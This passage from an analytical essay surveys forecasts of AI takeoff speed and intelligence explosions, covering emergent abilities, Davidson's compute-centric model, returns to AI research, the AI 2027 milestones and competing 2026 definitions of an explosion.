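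In reply, the commenter proposed giving an AI the written rules of a new board game about as complex as chess and seeing whether it plays as well as an average person who is also learning the game. If it did and there was no explosion, the commenter said, the theory would be wrong, unless the AI's developers had deliberately trained it to be shortsighted. But the commenter wasn't confident that anyone could make the game different enough from known games, and did not expect to find any such test convincing before the evidence became overwhelming. Inventing a whole new scientific field without human guidance, as a step towards some other goal, would certainly show that a system was an AGI, but the commenter admitted that this bar was too high. They had more hope for future methods of examining how an AI works inside.

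Even with that answer, the prediction is very hard to test before the event. Developers have since built far more general systems than text-davinci-003, and none of them has set off an intelligence explosion. The critic can count each one as evidence against the prediction, and the other commenter can reply that none of them had the crucial ability. But that reply becomes less convincing each time someone uses it without an independent test for the ability.

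The critic expected AI to get gradually better at research, and started counting when AI sped up progress more than making all human workers twice as fast would. From there, the critic guessed it would take two to eight years to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures most of a star's energy, though plausible views ranged from two months to twenty years. So even someone who rejected the bomb comparison could accept that progress would be extremely fast after that point.

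### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to offer direct evidence of jumps, although the GPT models had mostly continued the earlier trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. In the discussion reproduced in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the writer Gwern objected that this smooth trend could not be used to predict when a model would become useful. OpenAI's researchers could not have said in 2015 that interesting behavior would begin at around a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

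*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected many examples of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, for instance, got almost no arithmetic problems right, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied with the work on scoring mentioned earlier. They found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. Here is how such a rule can create a jump. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others:

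| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy per digit rises ten points with each model, but the final step adds 65 points to the score for whole answers. On a fifty-question test, models A and B would probably both score zero, and a researcher might conclude that they had no ability.

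The second column is still valid. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number has little use for nine correct digits, so smooth progress can produce a real jump in usefulness. The first column is better for anticipating such a jump, because a developer who had measured models A to D could have used it to predict model F's result if the trend continued.

Later work still found some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) measured models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the researchers gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) gave smaller models extra training on a task to forecast when larger ones would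 be able to do it. In some cases the forecasts worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

If the leading developers increased their computing power fourfold each year, that would give them about a year's warning, so a sudden rise on a graph need not surprise them. These experiments also concern single tasks. For the first AGI to be a similar jump, many abilities would have to cross their thresholds together, or AI research would have to depend heavily on one ability that appeared late.

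### Christiano in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration in AI would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs.

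Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted that the researcher had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, which makes the warning look like a reversal. He didn't mention his earlier forecasts in the statement. His timeline starts when AI research is fully automated, which he thought could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He wrote that within six months of that point, AI could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed this pace, almost twenty times the average, would produce superintelligence.

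This is an explosive aftermath in Garfinkel's sense, but it doesn't require sudden emergence. As Christiano argued in 2018, the last system before full automation could already be doing most of the research and speeding it up. He had also expected doubling times to shrink quickly once AI overtook human researchers. His new percentages are odds of losing control, which could also happen in a slow takeoff, so they don't replace the 30 percent he gave in 2021.

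The four-year test is harder to reconcile with the fastest version of Christiano's warning. He cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Suppose that happens, superintelligence follows six months later, in September 2028, and world output then doubles within a year. To pass the test, output would have to double between September 2024 and September 2028. If it grew by about 3 percent in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by 37 percent in each of the last two. Christiano offered this timetable only as a possibility, and superintelligence might take longer to affect the economy. But he had told Yudkowsky in 2021 that a full explosion as early as 2025 would mean his prediction was wrong, because he had assumed that the world would already have invested far more in AI by the time an explosion came.

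## 2023–2025: automated AI research becomes the starting point

Christiano's 2026 timetable starts with the full automation of AI research rather than with AGI, a starting point other forecasters had adopted between 2023 and 2025. It suits the argument for an intelligence explosion better, because a low-bar AGI such as IEET's household servant might not speed up research at all, while an AI that could do all of a laboratory's research might still be poor at law or medicine. Automation also comes in degrees, so forecasters can estimate how much AI would speed up research by doing 20, 50 or 90 percent of it, and use this to infer what the predecessor of a fully automated researcher could do.

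### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson took a step in this direction in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made this a priority, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks.

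At 20 percent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson admitted that choosing 20 percent was fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy. His takeoff ends roughly at AGI, where Bostrom's begins.

The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If new algorithms need a tenth as much computing for the same result, each unit of computing counts as ten. Davidson assumed that some huge amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount. The length of takeoff is then roughly a distance divided by a speed:

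years of takeoff ≈ gap in effective compute / yearly growth in effective compute

Davidson estimated that training AGI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20 percent of tasks, a gap of four factors of ten. The evidence was weak, and he considered anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five factors of ten. Data on human brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only about two factors of ten.

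Effective compute grows through better algorithms, better chips and more spending. In a simple version of the model, where AI doesn't help with any of this, effective compute roughly triples each year and takeoff lasts eight years. A more detailed version gives twelve years without AI's help and five with it. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median takeoff was about three years, but takeoff lasted under ten months in a tenth of the simulations and over twelve years in another tenth.

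Suppose that AI does a share x of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, so total output is at least 1/(1 − x) times what it was. Output can be higher if there are far more AI copies than there were workers, but the tasks that people still do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck, unlimited copies could raise output to at most 1/(1 − x)³ times what it was.

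| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The same formula applies to research. The full model gives smaller gains because physical equipment and computing power for experiments are also limited. But in either version, AI greatly helps research well before it can do everything.

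### Three years without a jump

In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson asked whether human-level AI would be a "bolt from the blue" or whether nearly as capable AI would exist many years earlier. In his model, nearly as capable AI does come first, but probably not by many years. These are the median results of the simulations:

| Years before AI can automate all tasks | Time for software to double in quality | Time for computing per dollar to double |
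|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

A year before full automation, software is improving about fifteen times as fast as it was nine years earlier. None of the systems responsible for that acceleration meets Davidson's standard for AGI.

The last system below the 100 percent mark could come very shortly before the first to reach it. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent as effective compute grows 10,000-fold. An AI that can do 90 percent of tasks then needs about a third as much effective compute as one that can do them all. At the pace in the table's last row, developers would close that gap in about ten weeks without increasing spending. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying.

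Davidson's model assumes that AI improves smoothly with more research, so its results can't count as evidence against a jump. Outside the model, he put the chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range at about 6 percent, using the same ten-year threshold as AI Impacts. This was the main reason he gave a takeoff of under a year a higher probability than his simulations produced.

The model also implies that if AI able to do 20 percent of tasks turns out to be much easier to build than people thought, while AGI remains just as hard, AGI will arrive sooner, because the weaker systems will have more time to speed up the research. Takeoff will also last longer, because it will start from a lower level. If the gap in difficulty between the two is narrow, AGI will arrive later and with less warning.

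Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. AGI would multiply the labor going into software research more than tenfold, and he thought the first doubling of software quality afterward would take a month or less. Whether later doublings would be faster depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

### When the feedback loop speeds up

Daniel Eth and Davidson took up that problem in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with AI that can replace any remote research worker at the companies advancing AI. They then hold the amount of computing hardware fixed, so all further progress must come from better software.

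They illustrated the loop with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, after which the number of AIs would be infinite. Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

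The general version uses a standard model from the economics of research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labor. β says how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, for instance, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

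g = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies add researchers. For g to stay constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labor. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Under full automation, AI supplies the research labor. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as good provides twice as much of it, so E grows in proportion to A. With suitable units, E equals A, and the growth rate becomes

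g = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each software doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The next table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
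|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Under 3 months |

Even with r at 0.7, too low for an intelligence explosion, software would become about 30 times better in the first year. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to a year of progress in today's leading systems, including the gains from more and better chips.

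The derivation also gives a reason to treat full automation as a special point. If AI does 95 percent of the research and people do the rest, better software increases only the AI's share of the labor. The human share eventually becomes a bottleneck, so r above 1 is not enough to keep progress accelerating. The last system before AGI could make research many times faster, but only a system that does all the research can sustain the acceleration without more people.

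Passing that point might not feel sudden inside the company, because the first such AI could need a great deal of computing to run. If it took thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms in general have improved by a median of about 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson considered this figure especially shaky.

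For fields closer to AI, Eth and Davidson relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, r was 1.4, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates measure how much less computing or data people need to get the same result. They don't count completely new abilities or improvements such as letting a trained model use tools. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson thought r might be between 1 and 4.

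Past researchers also got more computing power every year, which automated researchers on fixed hardware would not. Eth and Davidson therefore reduced their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. This range includes both fast acceleration and a rapid slowdown, so the data don't show whether the loop would explode. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticizes such estimates for relying on weak data and misspecified models.

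They gave several reasons why limited computing might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same computers. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before running them and stop the unpromising ones early.

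Cheaper experiments help most, because each improvement in efficiency makes the next round of experiments cheaper too. Removing bugs would speed up research without raising r much, because AI can't repeat the gain once it has removed nearly all of them.

Training time is another obstacle, because the most capable models take months to train. Eth and Davidson answered that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a developer could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. A two-month run would then take 20 days, and the next one could take about a week. AI could also improve through better tools and instructions, without retraining. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

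This answer is reasonable, but the developer in the example gives up a threefold improvement in each generation to save time. If efficiency gains became smaller, the developer would have less to divide between speed and ability.

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because fixed hardware limits what software can do. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) gave about a 60 percent chance that the whole explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They measured progress in years at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from additional computing.

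### AI 2027's four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from an even narrower ability: an AI that can do all the coding in AI research but not necessarily choose what to study. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional AI company. For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years people alone would need to reach the next one on fixed hardware, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

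| Milestone | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Years people alone would need for the next step | Simulated time to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman coder:** does the best coder's job, faster and cheaply | 5 times | 4 | 4 months |
| **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the best researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 times | 19 | 4 months |
| **Superintelligent AI researcher:** vastly better than the best researcher | 250 times | 95 | 2 months |
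| **Artificial superintelligence:** much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | | |

In the simulation's first step, four years of work would take almost ten months at five times the normal speed and about two months at 25 times. The speed rises during the step, so the simulated time falls between the two. The median time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year, but for a coder that arrived in March 2027, the 80 percent range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

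AGI isn't one of the milestones. If AGI means matching the best professionals in every field, the first AGI could arrive after the superhuman AI researcher, which would already have made AI progress at least 25 times faster. In that case, the intelligence explosion would have started well before AGI, and the AGI's predecessor might be only weeks old.

The ladder's steps are points that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose along a continuous process, not four large jumps. They gave a 15 percent chance that one step would be skipped because the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Their reason was that people are bad at predicting which skills will be hardest for AI. If coding turned out to be the last missing skill, research could speed up abruptly, much as the Atlantic speed record jumped once airplanes had enough range.

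The figures for research speed are much less certain than they look in the table. A superhuman coder works at least 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company runs 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that research would still go only about five times as fast, because the company has to wait for experiments and people still have to interpret the results.

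For the superhuman researcher, the forecasters began with workers who think 30 times faster. Such workers have a thirtieth as much computing for each hour of thought, which they estimated would reduce the speed-up to about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best one, then reduced the result to 26 because copies would share blind spots. Extending their method for the coder to the researcher gave 417, which they rejected as too high. That should also reduce confidence in the coder's figure. Some of the inputs came from surveys of five to eight people, and others were guesses.

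The 19 years for the second step depend on the returns to research. Suppose people needed ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best. The total then rises by half, from 10 to 15 years. Going twice that distance beyond the best researcher means raising the total by half two more times, to 22.5 and then about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If matching the best researcher had taken ten extra years instead of five, the second step would take 60 years.

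The five-year case implies an r of about 4, because a 50 percent increase in total research makes AI's contribution to progress five times as large. Davidson's estimate of r was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that he underweighted new abilities, which an older method might never reach with any amount of computing. For example, a chess champion who studied for billions of years would still lose to the best programs. This is a fair criticism of using efficiency alone, but it doesn't show how much higher r should be.

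They also discussed the opposite view, held by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, that r is probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data. On that view, even if an explosion started, it would soon fade and improve software efficiency less than tenfold.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a newer model from the AI 2027 forecasters, predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than their previous one. A major reason is that they now expect AI to speed up research less before it fully automates coding.

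### A decade in a year

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence by automating AI research. The AGI he described could do the work of an AI researcher, and companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. He argued that these copies might make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He put recent progress at about a factor of ten every two years, so a decade's worth would make algorithms about 100,000 times more efficient.

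Aschenbrenner's claim of a decade of progress in a year implies an average speed-up of 10 times. That falls between the speed-ups for AI 2027's superhuman coder (5 times) and superhuman researcher (25 times). His claim is less extreme than the AI 2027 forecast, in which software progress becomes hundreds of times faster within a year.

Davidson and Houlden measure progress in years that include the gains from more computing, so comparing their figures with Aschenbrenner's requires a conversion. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson treated three years of normal progress as three to four factors of ten in effective compute. Aschenbrenner's five factors of ten would then equal about four or five years of total progress. Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply a chance between 20 and 60 percent that a software explosion would achieve at least that much within a year.

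The years in AI 2027's table are different again, because they measure how long people would take without AI, with fixed hardware and a fixed number of researchers. Those people would face diminishing returns, so the 95 years before superintelligence contain much less progress than 95 years at recent rates would. The column adds up to 118 years compressed into about one, but that total isn't comparable with Aschenbrenner's decade.

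### Chips and factories

All these forecasts of what follows automated research concentrate on software, but AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) distinguished three possibilities in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*:

- **Software explosion.** AI improves algorithms and data, which developers can use on their existing computers.
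- **Chip-technology explosion.** AI also designs better chips. Each round takes longer, because factories have to make the new chips.
- **Full-stack explosion.** AI and robots also build more chip factories and the industries that supply them. This is the slowest loop, but it can increase the total amount of hardware enormously.

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress on its own can still contribute to a larger intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson reported that each doubling of cumulative research spending had historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, or five times for AI chips, though both figures may be too high. Suppose one AI workforce improves both software and chips, and each doubling of its cumulative research doubles software quality 0.7 times and chip performance 5 times. The same computing budget would eventually provide 5.7 doublings of research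 labor, far above the one doubling needed for acceleration, which software improvements alone would not reach.

The three explosions also require different abilities to start. Software research requires no physical work, and chip research requires some real-world experiments. Building factories requires a lot of physical work, which an AGI that only matches human intellectual ability might not be able to do. A software explosion could therefore begin before the first AGI, and a full-stack explosion could begin years after it.

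## 2026: what kind of growth counts as an explosion

Even if automated AI research is the right starting point, we still have to decide how fast progress must be to count as an explosion. Researchers gave several answers in 2026, none of which requires an AGI.

Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its result, with AI compressing years of advances into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration by its cause, as AI progress that accelerates because of AI alone while outside inputs such as human labor and training compute stay the same. Tadepalli also holds hardware and researchers fixed, but requires the growth rate to keep rising without leveling off. Ord distinguishes growth that is faster than exponential from growth towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the quantity would become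 infinite. People often treat the two as one.

| Definition | What has to happen | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Years of advances take months or less | Speed up AI research enormously. Their main calculation assumes that AI does all of it. |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Progress accelerates without more outside inputs | Enough research that each better model noticeably speeds up the work |
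| Tadepalli | The growth rate keeps rising with hardware and researchers fixed | A growing share of research tasks, but never all of them |
| Ord, faster than exponential | The growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed percentage | Some of the research, possibly with people doing the rest |
| Ord, asymptote | Capability becomes infinite at a finite date | Complete each round of improvement in a time that shrinks towards zero |

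Chan and colleagues want companies to report data that would help governments detect the start of an explosion, but they admit that a precise operational definition is tricky and leave it to future work. For now, two years of progress in eleven months and twenty years of progress in one month would both qualify as an explosion.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly progress could accelerate with the growth equation described earlier. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ−β). They averaged estimates for three areas of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01:

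λ − β = 0.39

2^0.39 ≈ 1.31

Each time software doubles in quality, progress becomes 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training. For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

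| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Software quality | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 15.1 | 64 times | 5 times |
| 9 | 17.2 | 512 times | Over 11 times |

At ten times the starting pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. But software advances only about 1.4 years' worth in the first twelve months, which is too slow to describe as years compressed into months. In roughly the last five months before the ninth doubling, it advances two years' worth. The same equation applies throughout, so people who agree on every number could still disagree by a year about when the explosion began.

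The equation reaches infinity less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues say that it breaks down as it approaches that point, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The last rows of the table are therefore much less reliable than the first.

The λ of 1.40 is also unusually high, since economists normally assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If we keep the same returns to research effort, r = 1.40/1.01 ≈ 1.39, but set λ to 1, then β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. The rate of acceleration therefore depends on the separate values of λ and β, even though r alone determines whether progress accelerates at all.

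### How far to trust r

The central estimates of r for the three areas run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues also give several reasons the true value might lie outside the estimates. Eth and Davidson had already allowed for two, the growth of computing power in past years and improvements such as better tool use. Chan and colleagues add that some methods, including the Transformer, help large models far more than small ones, so part of the measured progress may have depended on bigger computers. Researchers also measured reductions in the computing needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the computing needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research effort improves both equally.

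The estimates could also be too low, because they treat a more capable AI as a larger number of weaker ones, and a great many mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. The count of researchers is also rough, since it is based on the number of people publishing papers in a field. And economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, which is far from a tenfold acceleration.

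The calculation also ignores the computing power that experiments need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If the elasticity is zero, a laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding computing power achieves nothing. If it is well above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

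Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion isn't possible in the second case. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would make the largest models bigger and the necessary experiments would grow in proportion. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be before its results apply to the best models. This gap seems more serious to me than the uncertainty about r, since a favorable r would not matter if researchers had to wait for new computers.

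### Comparing each model with the one before

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when it switches to a better model. They measure a model's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their very rough calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining once each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 15 percent. In their example, the condition would hold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15 percent.

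This definition compares a system with its predecessor, and neither has to be an AGI. It also doesn't require a jump in capability. If one model added 14 percent per point and the next added 16 percent, only the second would meet the condition.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet reached the threshold of 15 percent per point. Even if AI had made research four times as productive, which they consider very likely too high, the gain would be only about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made research nine or ten times as productive over the same range of scores. But they think the effect of each point is growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

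Two of the researchers wrote in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that they want to forecast how capable AI will be. They therefore want to know whether the rapid growth of the past five years will speed up. Their definition suits that purpose but sets no minimum speed. Progress that rose from 50 percent a year to 51 and then 52 percent would qualify if AI alone caused the increase.

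Chan and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration necessary, though not sufficient, for an explosion in their sense. That requirement may be too strong. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster and then keeps it at that speed. A decade of progress would then take a year, and two years of progress would take less than three months, without any further acceleration. The initial speedup is itself an acceleration, so the two definitions conflict only if "self-sustaining" means that acceleration has to continue.

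### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli starts from a problem with the standard equations, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this by dividing AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

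Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to run AI that does the work of another 9,000. If the AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory never has more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labor, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. Learning new tasks can therefore raise the laboratory's output to at most ten times what the people could do alone.

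If the AI instead becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks that only people can do hold everything else up. With unlimited AI labor, the most research the laboratory could do, compared with people alone, is

1 / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. If people have to do 10 percent of the tasks, this puts the ceiling at about 370 times what they could do alone. If σ is zero, so that every task is equally indispensable, the ceiling is only 10 times what they could do alone. Davidson's 2023 model has the same kind of ceiling.

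Tadepalli calculates a return for each part. The efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability return is how many times the ceiling doubles. An explosion occurs if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one eventually determines how quickly progress accelerates.

The efficiency return comes from dividing two yearly growth rates, both in logarithmic units:

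efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research labor = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

No complete public list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli had to estimate capability indirectly, using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. That estimate relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

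To see how much these uncertainties matter, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. Insufficient efficiency alone prevented one in 37 percent, insufficient capability alone in 7 percent, and both together in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli chose the range of inputs to cover the published evidence, and he warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion.

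The efficiency figure matters most. It combines four estimates of yearly growth, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17. Dividing these by the growth in research labor gives returns from about 0.1 to 1.4. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

### An explosion with people still in the loop

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Eth and Davidson argued that people would eventually become a bottleneck if AI's share of the research stopped rising at 95 percent. Tadepalli's model still produces an explosion because the human share shrinks fast enough to keep people from becoming a bottleneck.

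For example, suppose AI can do 95 percent of research tasks and supplies 15 times as much labor as the people do. In his model, the laboratory's output is then simply the sum of the two. AI provides 15/16 of it, so the return on all research labor is

1.07 × 15/16 ≈ 1.003

This return is just above 1, so progress has begun to accelerate, and it will keep accelerating as AI becomes more efficient and does a larger share of the work. If AI supplied only ten times as much labor as people, the return would be 0.97, and progress would still be slowing. The system that starts this explosion can do all but one in twenty research tasks. If AGI means being able to do everything an AI researcher does, the explosion begins before the first AGI exists.

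However, such an explosion might be extremely slow. With an efficiency return of 1.07, each 1 percent increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by only 0.07 percent. If λ is 1 and efficiency starts out growing at 0.92 a year, progress would take about 15 years to become ten times faster. By then software would have to be more than a quadrillion times as efficient as at the start, and it would almost certainly reach some physical limit first. If the efficiency return were instead 2 and capability were no obstacle, the same acceleration would take about two years. Both cases are explosions by Tadepalli's definition, but the first might never compress years of progress into months.

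Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question. In the model, an AI that became better than any person at choosing what to study would count only as more efficient at that task. AI 2027's forecast relies heavily on such superhuman judgment, so the model's results don't directly test it.

### Growth towards infinity

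In Tadepalli's model, an explosion always means reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equations, in which, as in Moravec's, capability A grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself. But suppose that

dA/dt = A log A

Growth is then faster than exponential, because the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date. Tadepalli's definition would exclude this case, because it requires each 1 percent improvement in AI to raise the growth rate by at least some fixed proportion, and here the proportional increase shrinks towards zero.

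Ord thinks this equation could describe real research. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with log A because they learn a little from one another, their combined progress would be proportional to A log A. But he admits that this is a narrow case, which even slightly diminishing returns could invalidate.

His stronger argument is that feedback comes in rounds. An AI has to design its successor, and somebody or something has to train it before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that growth has an asymptote if and only if two things are true:

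- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an unlimited amount.

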